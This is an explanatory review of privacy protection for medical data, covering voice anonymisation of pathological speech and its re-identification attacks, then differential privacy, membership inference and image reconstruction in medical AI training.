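Software can disguise a voice well enough to prevent an ordinary speaker recogniser from identifying the patient and still leave many speech disorders detectable. An attacker who trains a recogniser on disguised speech can identify speakers much more reliably, and the disguises that resist such an attacker usually remove more signs of disease. How much diagnostic information is lost depends on whether the disorder affects the sound of the voice, the timing of speech or the choice of words.

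### Where identity and disease overlap

When someone speaks, air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate, and how fast they vibrate sets the pitch. The throat, mouth and nose then strengthen certain frequencies, called resonances. These change with the vowel but also depend on the size and shape of the speaker's vocal tract, so they help to identify the speaker. Pitch, rhythm and choice of words also differ between people.

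Disease can alter the same features of a voice that identify the speaker. Damage to the vocal folds makes a voice breathy or hoarse. Parkinson's disease can make the pitch flat or shaky and slur the consonants. A cleft palate lets air escape through the nose, which changes the resonances. People with Alzheimer's disease may pause for longer and struggle to find words. A slow, halting rhythm could therefore be a symptom, a personal habit or both. The signs of disease are not confined to a separate part of the recording that software could leave unchanged while altering the rest.

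It is unclear whether illness makes a voice easier to recognise. *The Impact of Speech Anonymization on Pathology and Its Limits* (Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2024) found an equal error rate (EER) of 3.0% for patients and 5.2% for healthy speakers in a large German collection, so patients seemed easier to recognise. But more than 90% of the healthy speakers were children, whose voices were harder to tell apart. In a Spanish-language collection where patients and healthy speakers were of similar ages, people with Parkinson's disease were slightly harder to recognise than healthy speakers, with an EER of 3.8% against 2.0%.

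### Shifting the resonances

The McAdams method changes a voice by moving its resonances. It needs no training data and works in five steps:

1. The software cuts the speech into short frames.
2. In each frame, it finds a formula that predicts each sound sample from the ones just before it. The formula captures the resonances, and the part it fails to predict contains mostly the buzz or hiss from the vocal folds.
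3. It expresses each resonance as an angle φ between 0 and π, where π stands for the highest frequency in the recording.
4. It replaces φ with φ^α, where α is the McAdams coefficient.
5. It combines the new resonances with the unchanged buzz or hiss to produce the disguised speech.

Suppose the highest frequency is 8,000 Hz and α is 0.8. A resonance at 500 Hz moves up to about 690 Hz, and one at 3,500 Hz moves down to about 3,280 Hz. Resonances near 2,550 Hz, where φ is 1, hardly move. An α of 1 changes nothing, and lower values change the voice more. Many systems pick α at random for each recording so that an attacker cannot simply reverse one fixed shift.

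The method leaves the timing, the words and most of the sound from the vocal folds unchanged. That should help a doctor hear hoarseness, but an attacker can use the same features to identify the patient.

### Rebuilding speech in another voice

Neural methods separate speech into components and rebuild it. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system from a series of public competitions in disguising voices. The system extracts the sounds spoken, the pitch curve and an embedding of the speaker. It then finds the 200 speakers in a pool whose embeddings are farthest from the original, and averages the embeddings of 100 of them chosen at random. Another network generates speech from the original sounds, the original pitch curve and the averaged embedding.

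The separation is never perfect, and the numbers that describe the sounds still contain traces of the speaker. Some systems therefore replace each set of numbers with the nearest entry in a limited list. This removes fine differences between speakers, but could also remove those between clear and slurred consonants.

A simpler method, kNN-VC, changes the voice without separating content from identity. It turns each frame of speech into a list of numbers, finds the four most similar frames in recordings of another speaker, and replaces the frame with their average. The result keeps the patient's timing. Alternatively, a system can transcribe the speech and have a synthetic voice read out the text, which preserves only the words, along with any transcription errors.

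### Four speech disorders

In a 2024 study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used recordings of 2,742 German speakers. The patients had dysarthria (poor control of the speech muscles), dysglossia (changes to the tongue or other parts of the mouth, for example from cancer), dysphonia (a disorder of the vocal folds) or a cleft lip and palate. Adults read a fable aloud and children named pictures. The researchers applied the McAdams method with α between 0.75 and 0.90, then measured how well software recognised the speakers and detected each disorder.

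| Disorder | EER before | EER after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria | 1.8% | 36.6% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Dysglossia | 1.8% | 34.3% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Dysphonia | 2.2% | 38.9% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Cleft lip and palate | 7.0% | 32.2% | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Disguising the voices seems to have barely worsened diagnosis, but the adult patients were about 60 on average and the healthy adults were 24. A model could have scored well partly by telling older voices from younger ones, and the disguise may have preserved the signs of age. The result for cleft lip and palate is more convincing because the two groups of children were closer in age, at about 10 and 13.

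The researchers also tried shifting the pitch and rebuilding the sound with a neural network called a vocoder. This reduced the AUROC for dysarthria to 0.91. For cleft lip and palate, passing the recordings through the vocoder without changing the pitch reduced the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.91. The vocoder was trained on healthy English speakers, so it may have smoothed away unusual sounds, much as face-swapping networks smooth away a rash.

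### What a specialist hears

A diagnostic model may use cues that no doctor would notice, so Tayebi Arasteh, Afza and colleagues (2025) tested human listeners in *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech*. Ten people heard original and disguised recordings of 180 speakers from the same collection, with 30 from each patient group, 30 healthy adults and 30 healthy children.

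The listeners could tell which version was disguised 91% of the time, and their average rating of the sound quality fell from 79 to 49 out of 100. The study did not test whether listeners could recognise the speakers.

A voice disorders specialist with 35 years of experience graded the severity of every recording from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) without knowing which were disguised. The grade stayed the same for 144 speakers and changed by one point for the other 36. Agreement between the grades for original and disguised recordings, measured by weighted κ (which penalises large disagreements more than small ones), was 0.87 to 0.94 for dysarthria, dysglossia and dysphonia. It was only 0.57 for cleft lip and palate, even though the disguise had not reduced the diagnostic model's performance for that condition.

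Nearly all the changes made the speaker seem more ill. Of 57 healthy volunteers who got a grade of 0 on the original recording, 14 got a 1 on the disguised version. The specialist explained that the leftover noise could sound like hoarseness. In a screening programme, errors at that rate would send many healthy people for further tests. But the specialist graded each version only once, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between hearings.

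### Parkinson's disease

In *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech*, Franzreb, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) compared kNN-VC with transcription and resynthesis on two collections of Spanish speech. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of patients the software finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. Scores on the original recordings were 79 to 86 out of 100.

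A detector trained on original speech scored 54 to 70 on speech disguised with kNN-VC. A new detector trained on the disguised speech scored 74 to 82. The disguised speech therefore still contained much of the information about the disease, but in a form that the old detector could not use. A patient who disguises their voice before sending it to an existing diagnostic service may get a wrong result, even if the disguise preserves the signs of disease.

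kNN-VC hardly changed the length of pauses, but it made the pitch curve smoother and the voice louder. The smoothing probably removed tremor and sudden breaks in pitch, because the healthy speakers who supplied the replacement frames did not have them. Transcription and resynthesis removed much more, and even new detectors scored only 49 to 64.

The McAdams method may also be less suitable for Parkinson's disease than the German results suggest. In 2024, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried it on one of these Spanish collections, using a model to predict how long speakers could hold a sound. The correlation fell from 0.71 on the original speech to 0.57 with a fixed α and 0.42 with a random one. A random α makes the disguise harder to reverse, but it also adds differences between recordings that are unrelated to the disease.

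### Depression and dementia

The best disguise also depends on what the patient is asked to say. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (Cui, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on 14 diagnostic tasks in five languages, and trained a new model for each disguise. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of these tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of patients and the share of healthy people that the model classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

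| Task | Original | McAdams | Neural voice conversion | Transcription and resynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, interview | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depression, reading aloud | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Alzheimer's disease, describing a picture | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Parkinson's disease, mixed tasks | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Paralysed vocal fold, one sentence | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
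| Cleft palate, repeating sentences | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

In an interview, a depressed person's words can reveal the illness, and transcription preserves those words. When everyone reads the same fable, only their voices can differ, and replacing them with a synthetic voice removes that difference. The small gains and losses in the table mean little, because accuracy on the depression interviews varied by about nine percentage points between test runs.

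Cui and colleagues also built CASA, software in which a language model picks a disguise, checks the results and tries again if the disguise fails. A disguise passes if the EER is at least 20% and balanced accuracy falls by less than three percentage points. Two tasks also require the software to find spoken names and other personal details. CASA passed on all 14 tasks, while the best single method passed on eight.

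Choosing a disguise for each task makes sense, but the score of 14 out of 14 is probably too high. CASA tries disguises until the measurements meet its targets, then reports those same measurements as its results. Because results vary so much between runs, some disguises could pass by chance. It would be fairer to choose the disguise using one group of patients and test it on another.

*Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) describes a method that reduced the F1 score for detecting dementia only from 0.83 to 0.79. However, the speaker recogniser's equal error rate (EER) was 53% before protection and 54% afterwards. The recogniser could not match these speakers even from the original recordings, so its failure on the protected ones is not evidence that the method protects privacy.

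### When the attacker trains on disguised speech

*The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports on the first VoicePrivacy competition, which tested disguises against three kinds of attacker. The weakest compares a disguised recording with an ordinary recording of a known person. A stronger attacker disguises the known person's recording too, and the strongest also trains the speaker-recognition system on disguised speech.

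One system appeared to give perfect protection against the weakest attacker, with an EER above 50%, but its EER fell to 3.75% when the attacker disguised both recordings, close to the 3.29% for unprotected speech. Two disguised recordings of the same person matched because the system had given people new voices that were still easy to tell apart. The digital mask for faces showed the same weakness when masks were compared with masks. Training on disguised speech substantially lowered the EER for all six systems tested against the strongest attacker.

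The 2024 competition therefore used the strongest kind of attacker from the start. Unprotected speech had an EER of 4.6%. Systems based on kNN-VC typically stayed at or below 10%, while one that transcribed and resynthesised the speech reached 49.5%. But after that processing, software could identify the speaker's emotion only 31% of the time, compared with 71% on the original speech and 25% for guessing among the four emotions. A clinic assessing depression might need the emotional cues that system removed.

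Even these figures overstated the protection. A follow-up contest, *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), invited teams to attack seven of the systems. The best attackers lowered the EER by between 25% and 44% of its previous value, mostly by starting from a better recogniser and adapting it to disguised speech. The strongest disguises still had an EER above 25%, which is moderate protection. Other researchers have since recognised disguised speakers from the timing of their sounds. That will be hard to prevent in medical recordings, because the same timing can help detect Parkinson's disease.

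Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ran a similar attack in their 2024 study of German patients. They trained a recogniser on original and disguised recordings of English audiobook readers, then used it on the patients. The attack undid most of the McAdams disguise's protection without training on any recordings of patients or Germans. The EER was only 7% for dysarthria, 9% for dysglossia, 10% for dysphonia and 12% for cleft lip and palate.

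The study nevertheless concludes that the protection is sufficient for a large collection. At an EER of 32.8%, a search for one person among 2,742 speakers would return about 898 wrong matches. But the recogniser scores each match, so an attacker could check the highest-scoring ones first, and the right person may be near the top. At an EER of 10%, there would be only about 270 wrong matches. The rank-1 rate, which is how often the right person gets the highest score, would show the risk more clearly.

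Cui and colleagues also tested CASA against a trained attacker and report an average EER of 34%. They trained this attacker only on speech that CASA had transcribed and resynthesised, although CASA used other disguises for some tasks. For cleft palate it used the McAdams method, which had an EER of 21% against an ordinary recogniser. An attacker trained on McAdams speech would probably do better, as one did with the German patients.

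### What the words give away

Even a perfect voice disguise does not hide a patient's identity if they say their name. Cui and colleagues used recordings of cleft palate patients in which a clinician first asks for the patient's name and age. They also used recordings of crisis hotline calls, which last 39 minutes on average and may include names, places and telephone numbers.

CASA transcribes each recording, and a language model running on the researchers' own computers marks the personal details. The software then covers those parts of the recording with noise, or removes them from the text before resynthesis. Measured against details that people had marked by hand, the model's F1 score was 0.91 for the cleft palate recordings and 0.86 for the hotline. If the hotline errors were evenly split between missed details and false alarms, the model missed about 14% of the details. A single missed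 name can identify a caller. Transcription software also makes more mistakes with children, dialects and severe speech disorders, so it may fail to transcribe a name.

Even after names are removed and the voice is disguised, someone who knows the caller may recognise them from their account of a divorce or an accident. Software can also identify speakers by their habits of speech, such as favourite words and phrases. One team in the attacker contest trained its entry only on text, although it broke the rules by using an undeclared language model.

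The experiments by Franzreb and colleagues suggest that the speaking task affects how well a patient's identity can be hidden. In one collection, people with Parkinson's disease talked about their daily routine. After transcription and resynthesis, a trained recogniser still had an EER of 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In the other, they described a picture, and the EER was 51%. Part of the difference may come from the test, which matched two halves of the same monologue, so both halves of a daily routine could mention the same job or family. Even so, a hospital that plans to share recordings would do better to ask patients to describe a standard drawing than to talk about their lives.

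Rewriting the transcript could hide more of a person's style, but in dementia the choice of words is itself a sign of disease.

### Sharing spectrograms in place of recordings

Bridge2AI-Voice, a North American project that collects voices for medical research, leaves the audio out of its main release. Bridge2AI (2025) describes a version with data from 19,271 recordings of 442 adults, including people with voice, neurological, mood and respiratory disorders. A separate release covers 41,831 recordings of 656 children and teenagers, according to PhysioNet, which hosts the data.

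Researchers must accept an agreement before they receive spectrograms, which show the energy at each frequency over time, and other measurements such as pitch. *PhysioNet's Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement* requires them to follow US government security standards and to report any re-identification immediately. To get the adults' original recordings, researchers must apply to an access committee and have their institution sign off, according to *PhysioNet's Bridge2AI-Voice*.

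The project classes the spectrograms as low risk, but speaker recognition systems use much the same measurements, so an attacker may be able to compute a voice print from the spectrograms without reconstructing the audio.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues converted German patients' speech into spectrograms and then used a vocoder to turn these back into sound, without changing the pitch. An ordinary speaker recogniser's equal error rate (EER) rose from about 2% to between 7% and 11% for the adults, and from 7% to 23% for patients with a cleft lip and palate. Most of the adults were therefore still easy to recognise, and a vocoder trained on similar patients might preserve their voices better.

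Nobody seems to have published an attempt to identify people from Bridge2AI's spectrograms, which may contain more or less detail than the ones in that experiment. Until someone tries, the access agreement probably protects speakers more dependably than withholding the audio does. A table with only the average pitch and pause length of each recording would reveal much less about the speaker, but researchers could not use it to look for signs of disease that nobody had thought to measure.

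## What does differential privacy promise when a model learns from patients, and what does it cost?

A hospital can keep its recordings and share only a model trained on them, but the model may still reveal something about the patients. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn from the model about one patient's data. Developers enforce this limit by adding noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate. The loss is often small with many thousands of patients and a loose limit, but a strict limit with only a few hundred patients may make the model useless. Differential privacy does not alter the original recordings, so anyone who steals the hospital's photographs can still see the patients' faces.

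### What a trained model can reveal

A model often does better on its training examples than on new ones, a gap called overfitting. If it gives a diagnosis with 99% confidence for one photograph of a drooping eyelid and 80% for a very similar one, the first may come from its training data. Membership inference attacks rely on such differences. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites a 2018 result that ties the attacker's advantage to overfitting.

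Some patients are at much higher risk than others. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) cites a large audit of medical imaging models in which the risk was concentrated in a small share of patients and rose with the size of the model. It also cites evidence that models memorise rare and distinctive examples more easily. A patient with an unusual face or a rare syndrome may therefore be easier to detect than the average result of an attack suggests.

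Testing a model against an attack is not enough to show that the model is safe. Wang, Baracaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, found large differences between attack methods, and even between repeated versions of the same method, so if one attack fails to detect a patient, another may succeed. A mathematical limit avoids this problem because it covers every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

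With membership inference, an attacker can only confirm a suspicion about someone they already know something about. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers the training example itself. This is easiest with access to the gradients, lists of numbers that the training software uses to make the model fit an example better. Hospitals that train a model together may send such information to a central server.

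A gradient can contain a picture. For example, a very simple model might multiply the brightness of each pixel by a weight and add up the results. If the model's output is also its training penalty, the gradient for each weight equals the brightness of its pixel, so the full list of gradients is the picture. Real models are more complicated, and averaging over many patients mixes their pictures together, but a malicious server could choose a simple model and process one patient at a time.

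Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024), in *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders*, tried a reconstruction attack on a recording of a healthy 26-year-old man. They describe the result from a model without differential privacy as almost perfect, but their measurements suggest a rougher copy, with error stronger than the original signal. With differential privacy, the error was far larger and the result did not resemble the recording. They tested only one recording, so the result does not show how often the attack works.

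### What ε and δ mean

Let *M* be a training program that uses random noise. Let *D* be a set of patient records and *D*′ the same set with one record removed. The program satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The same must hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped. Pr means probability, and the randomness comes from the noise in the training program. *S* could be, for example, all the models that assign more than 95% probability to their diagnosis for a particular patient's photograph. e is about 2.718, and ε is the privacy budget. If a model trained without the patient's data has a 10% chance of being in *S*, then at ε = 1, ignoring δ, a model trained with her data has at most about a 27% chance. At ε = 0 the two chances would have to be equal, and the model could learn nothing from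 anyone.

This limit also restricts what an attacker can conclude. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the training set, which is odds of 1 to 1. Seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker's certainty can rise to at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The table shows this ceiling for several budgets, and for an attacker who starts at 1%. It ignores δ.

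| ε | Highest certainty after starting at 50% | Highest certainty after starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 1 the attacker remains unsure, while at ε = 8 the guarantee allows the attacker to become nearly certain, although a real attack may achieve much less. The limit holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the training set and everything about the training program except the random noise.

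The same calculation helps to interpret the attack that Tian and colleagues ran on their own system, ROFI. The attack flagged 1.4% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Under a guarantee of ε = 1, no attack with that false-alarm rate could flag more than 2.7%. The result for ROFI is lower, but it comes from one attack, and another might flag more members.

The second number, δ, allows for a small chance that the main limit fails. It has to be very small, because a program that published each patient's full record with probability δ would still satisfy the definition. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, recommend a δ no larger than one divided by the number of records. The speech study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set δ to 0.001 with 1,979 people in the training set, about twice the recommended maximum. With that δ,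 a program could publish the full records of about two people on average and still satisfy the definition, although the usual training method does not fail in this way.

Differential privacy has some advantages over disguising a recording. Its guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, and no later processing of the model can weaken it. The privacy losses from several models trained on the same patients also add up predictably. If a hospital retrains its model every month at ε = 1 and releases each version, the total ε for a patient whose data it uses all year could reach 12.

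Like the European "no inference" criterion, the guarantee still allows a model to learn what a disease looks like in general.

### How to train with noise

The standard method is DP-SGD, a modified form of the ordinary training procedure. It repeats these steps:

1. The software picks a random batch of training examples.
2. It computes a separate gradient **g** for each example.
3. It shrinks any gradient that is longer than a limit *C*, by multiplying **g** by min(1, *C*/‖**g**‖), where ‖**g**‖ is the gradient's length. This is called clipping.
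4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σ*C* to each number in the total, and divides by the batch size.
5. It uses the noisy average to adjust the model slightly.

Suppose the clipping limit *C* is 1 and one patient's gradient is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. A gradient of (0.3, 0.4), with a length of 0.5, stays the same. Clipping therefore stops any example from moving the total by more than 1, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether a particular example contributed.

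Each round of training reveals a little about the patients in it. A program called a privacy accountant works out the combined ε from the amount of noise, the number of rounds and the share of the data in each batch. Developers normally train until the model stops improving, but with DP-SGD they have to plan the length of training in advance because extra rounds require more noise or a larger ε.

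The method also rules out some useful techniques, such as batch normalisation. This adjusts each example using the others in its batch, so one patient's influence cannot be separated from another's. Developers usually replace it with normalisation that treats each example on its own.

### One image or one patient?

The definition compares datasets that differ by one record, but a record may be an image, a video frame or everything the hospital holds on a patient. Many medical studies protect single images, so a patient who contributes several gets a weaker guarantee than the reported ε suggests.

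Suppose a clinic trains a model on video frames with ε = 1 per frame, and one patient contributes ten frames. Removing each frame can change the probability of a result by a factor of e, so removing all ten can change it by a factor of e¹⁰, and the patient's guarantee may be as weak as ε = 10. The ceiling on an attacker's certainty then rises from 73% to 99.995%. The allowance δ could also rise, from one in a million to about 1.3%. A ten-second video at 25 frames per second has 250 frames, enough to make the guarantee meaningless.

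Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification*, protect individual radiographs rather than each patient's full set, although their collection of 224,316 images from 65,240 patients averages 3.4 images per patient. Tests of attacks can have the same weakness. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) tested whether a model had learned from one slice of a scan, but not whether it had learned from any image of the same patient.

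A clinic can protect each patient, rather than each frame, by keeping all of a patient's frames together when it picks a batch and clipping their combined gradient, so that ten frames have no more influence than one. This makes training harder, because the amount of noise the model needs now depends on the number of patients. Cai and colleagues' stroke videos, for example, contain thousands of frames but come from only 113 patients.

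### How much accuracy models lose

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of differential privacy in medical AI. Models usually remained useful with ε near 10 but often lost a lot of accuracy with ε near 1. The table gives some of the results they collected.

| Data and measure | Without privacy | Stricter budget | Looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs, AUROC | 0.90 | 0.84 (ε = 0.5) | 0.87 (ε = 7.9) |
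| Abdominal CT scans, AUROC | 0.997 | 0.92 (ε = 0.5) | 0.993 (ε = 8) |
| MRI scans, accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (ε = 1) | 90% (ε = 10) |
| Close-up photographs of skin lesions, accuracy | 69.1% | 43% (ε = 3) | 61.2% (ε = 10) |
| Lung cancer tissue slides, accuracy | 82% | 81% (ε = 2.9) | 78% (ε = 10) |

The model performed worse on tissue slides with the looser budget, although less noise should have improved its performance. Chance or a difference in training may explain this, and other small differences in the table may be no more meaningful. Many of the studies also omitted the amount of noise, the value of δ or the method for calculating ε, so their budgets are hard to compare.

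The review describes privacy budgets (ε) of about 5 to 10 as "strong" privacy, a common label for them in this field. But at ε = 10, the guarantee allows an attacker's certainty to rise from 50% to 99.995%. A hospital that chooses such a budget is relying mainly on evidence that real attacks are much less successful than the guarantee allows.

### A better starting point

Developers usually build a medical model by starting with a network already trained on other images, then adjusting it to the medical task. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of starting network matters under differential privacy. They used 591,884 chest radiographs from five collections and trained models to detect four conditions and recognise radiographs without findings.

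| Starting point | AUROC without privacy | AUROC at ε ≤ 1 | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 0.87 | 0.82 | 5.1 |
| Chest radiographs, with private pretraining | 0.84 | 0.77 | 7.3 |
| 1.7 billion web images without labels | 0.86 | 0.73 | 12.5 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.85 | 0.67 | 17.8 |
| No pretraining | 0.64 | 0.52 | 11.8 |

Without differential privacy, the four pretrained models performed similarly. At the strictest privacy budget, the one pretrained on radiographs performed far better than the others, probably because it had already learned to detect the same findings and needed only small adjustments, so the noise disrupted less. It also trained at half the learning rate of the models pretrained on other images, which may account for some of its lead.

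The radiographs used for pretraining also come from patients, and the best model was pretrained on them without formal privacy protection. Pretraining with differential privacy protected them at ε = 7.93 per radiograph, but lowered the final AUROC by about five points. A hospital that reports only the ε of its own training may therefore leave out a risk to the patients whose radiographs were used for pretraining.

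Training fewer parameters can also help, because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. Low-rank adaptation leaves most of the network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried this with the radiograph-trained model on two collections. At the strictest privacy budget, it roughly halved the loss, from 3.8 to 1.8 points on one and from 5.5 to 2.5 on the other.

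### Why small groups of patients lose most

In a small collection, each patient's data is used in training more often. If a batch holds 100 patients, someone in a collection of 1,000 has a 10% chance of being in each batch, compared with 0.1% in a collection of 100,000. More appearances reveal more about the patient, so the software has to add more noise to stay within the same privacy budget. Smaller batches would reduce the number of appearances, but the software would average the noise over fewer patients.

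The smallest collection in the 2026 study had 12,000 training radiographs. On that collection, a model pretrained on everyday photographs lost 29 points at the strictest privacy budget, compared with 13 to 17 points on the four larger collections. The model pretrained on radiographs lost only 3.8 points. Good pretraining can therefore make up for a lack of patients, at least when the pretraining images closely match the new task.

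Models trained from scratch do much worse. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) trained one to outline liver tumours using a dataset of only 131 CT scans. Its Dice score, which measures how well its outlines overlapped with the real tumours, was only 0.28 out of 1 even without privacy, and fell to 0.01 at ε = 1. An earlier version of the paper, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), notes that most medical AI approved in the United States at the time had been trained on fewer than 1,000 examples.

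A small group within a large collection can have a similar problem. Its patients contribute few gradients, so the noise can hide what they have in common. Clipping can make this worse because it shrinks large gradients, which unusual patients tend to produce.

In the 2026 study, patients aged 70 and over usually had the lowest AUROC. For the model that started from radiographs, the strictest privacy budget widened the gap between the best and worst age groups from 3.9 to 4.4 points. Averaged over the collections, the AUROC of the worst group by age or sex fell by 5.9 points, slightly more than the 5.1-point fall across all patients. When the model started from everyday photographs, the age gap narrowed from 6.6 to 6.2 points, but only because the model became much worse for everyone. A hospital should therefore check accuracy in the worst-affected group as well as the gap between groups.

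### Private training on disordered speech

The speech study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used recordings of 2,839 German speakers. The model classified speech as healthy or as showing dysarthria, dysglossia, or cleft lip and palate. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% without differential privacy to 95.3% at ε = 7.51, so the error rate rose about fivefold, from 0.9% to 4.7%. At ε = 0.87, accuracy was 88.3%.

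As with the disguised German voices, age may have made this task too easy. Nearly all the healthy speakers in the training set were under 30, and nearly all those with dysarthria or dysglossia were over 30. The age of a voice is a strong and common pattern that a model could still learn despite a lot of noise. If the model used it, the result understates how much privacy would reduce the performance of a model that had to rely on the signs of disease.

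A second test avoided that problem by comparing 50 people with Parkinson's disease with 50 healthy people of similar ages. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 69.5% at ε = 7.42. When the model started from a network trained on about 360 hours of English audiobooks, it reached 78.8% at a stricter ε of 4.39. The audiobook readers were healthy and spoke another language, so pretraining can help even when its data differ from the patients' recordings. These figures are uncertain because the collection includes only 100 people.

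The losses also varied between groups of German speakers. For cleft lip and palate, accuracy at ε = 7.51 fell by about 4 points among children and by about 10 among people aged 15 to 29. The training set had 290 children with the condition and only 37 people in the older group. The test set had 21 people in the older group, so the exact difference is unreliable.

Tighter privacy did not always widen the gaps. The gap between these two age groups was smaller at ε = 0.87 because the children's results had fallen too. For dysarthria, however, the difference in accuracy between women and men grew from 1 point without differential privacy to 1.9 at ε = 7.51 and 6.5 at ε = 0.87, with lower accuracy for men.

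### What may be different for faces

None of these models were trained on clinical photographs of faces, and the review by Mohammadi and colleagues lists no DP-SGD study that used them. The closest data are close-up photographs of skin lesions, where accuracy fell by 26 points at ε = 3. The figures for radiographs and speech can therefore give an eye clinic only a rough idea of what to expect.

Face collections are often much smaller than radiograph collections. Yoo and Shin's system for measuring eyelids used 612 images of 209 patients, while the smallest radiograph collection had 12,000 training images. A clinic could start from a network trained on public photographs of faces, which might help as the audiobooks did with speech. But a network trained to recognise people learns to ignore changes in a person's face, such as a newly drooping eyelid.

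Common conditions with a simple sign, such as ptosis, are probably the best candidates for private training. Rare genetic syndromes are much harder. Suppose a collection includes three patients with a syndrome, each with one photograph, and ε is 1. Ignoring δ, the chance that the model learns to recognise the syndrome is at most e³, or about 20, times the chance for a model trained without those patients. If the model trained without them would succeed by luck 1% of the time, the model trained with them can succeed at most about 20% of the time. Better software cannot raise this limit, because it follows from the guarantee that the model won't depend heavily on a few people.

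Membership inference may also be a more practical threat with faces. An attacker is unlikely to have a neighbour's chest radiograph, but can often find the neighbour's photograph online. The attack would be weaker with a different photograph from the one in the training set, though no result here shows by how much.

### Can a very large ε still help?

Ziller and colleagues argue that hospitals worry too much about the attacker in the formal definition of differential privacy. That attacker already has the patient's picture and wants to know only whether it was in the training set. Patients probably care more about someone reconstructing a picture of them without ever having seen it. Reconstruction requires far more information than a yes-or-no answer, so adding much less noise might be enough to prevent it.

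To test this, the researchers simulated a malicious server that could choose the model and its training settings but had no information about what the pictures showed. They counted a picture as reconstructed if the server's version scored above 80% on a standard measure of similarity to the original. The table shows their results for 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. The model classified each lesion by whether it needed immediate treatment, with a score of 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

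| ε | Model's score | Highest possible share reconstructed by a worst-case attacker | Share reconstructed by the simulated server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.03% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.37 | 1.22% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.43 | 22.3% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 0.52 | 100% | 0% |
| No privacy | 0.52 | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 1 billion, the formal guarantee is worthless and the model is as accurate as one trained without differential privacy. Yet the small amount of noise stopped this attack completely. The researchers conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. They also warn that their results do not justify arbitrarily large privacy budgets, because future attacks may work better.

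Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, including Ziller, soon developed a stronger attack. In *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024), they call it "overly optimistic" to assume that attackers know nothing about the pictures. They took the noisy pictures that the earlier kind of attack recovers and cleaned them with a diffusion model, which had learned what pictures of that kind usually look like.

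They tested the attack on public portraits and other pictures, and measured the ratio of signal to noise. Below a ratio of about 20, the reconstructed pictures began to differ from the originals. In one example, hair colour became unreliable below that point, but an attacker could still infer the person's gender until the ratio fell to about 5. At 5 or below, the reconstructed pictures were unrelated to the originals. An attacker could also clean the same noisy picture several times and trust the features that stayed the same.

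If Ziller and colleagues used a clipping limit of 1, their noise at ε = 1 billion corresponds to a ratio of about 50 for the skin photographs. An attacker with a good model of such photographs might therefore have recovered some of them. The risk is probably greater for faces, because anyone can download a diffusion model trained on portraits. Schwethelm and colleagues' attack worked less well when they used a model trained on everyday pictures to reconstruct faces or chest radiographs.

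Both attacks give the server unusual power. A hospital that inspected the model before training could notice that someone had designed it to leak pictures. The number of patients in each batch also matters. In the earlier version of their paper, Ziller and colleagues report that even without differential privacy, a server using a normal batch of 3,328 scans could reconstruct fewer than 5% of the pictures in their largest collection.

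Adding a little noise is therefore a sensible precaution when it barely reduces accuracy, but a hospital should not present ε = 1 billion as a privacy guarantee. That setting gives no formal protection against membership inference, which is a serious gap if everyone in the training set has the same disease.

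## Can calibrated noise be added to the face image itself?

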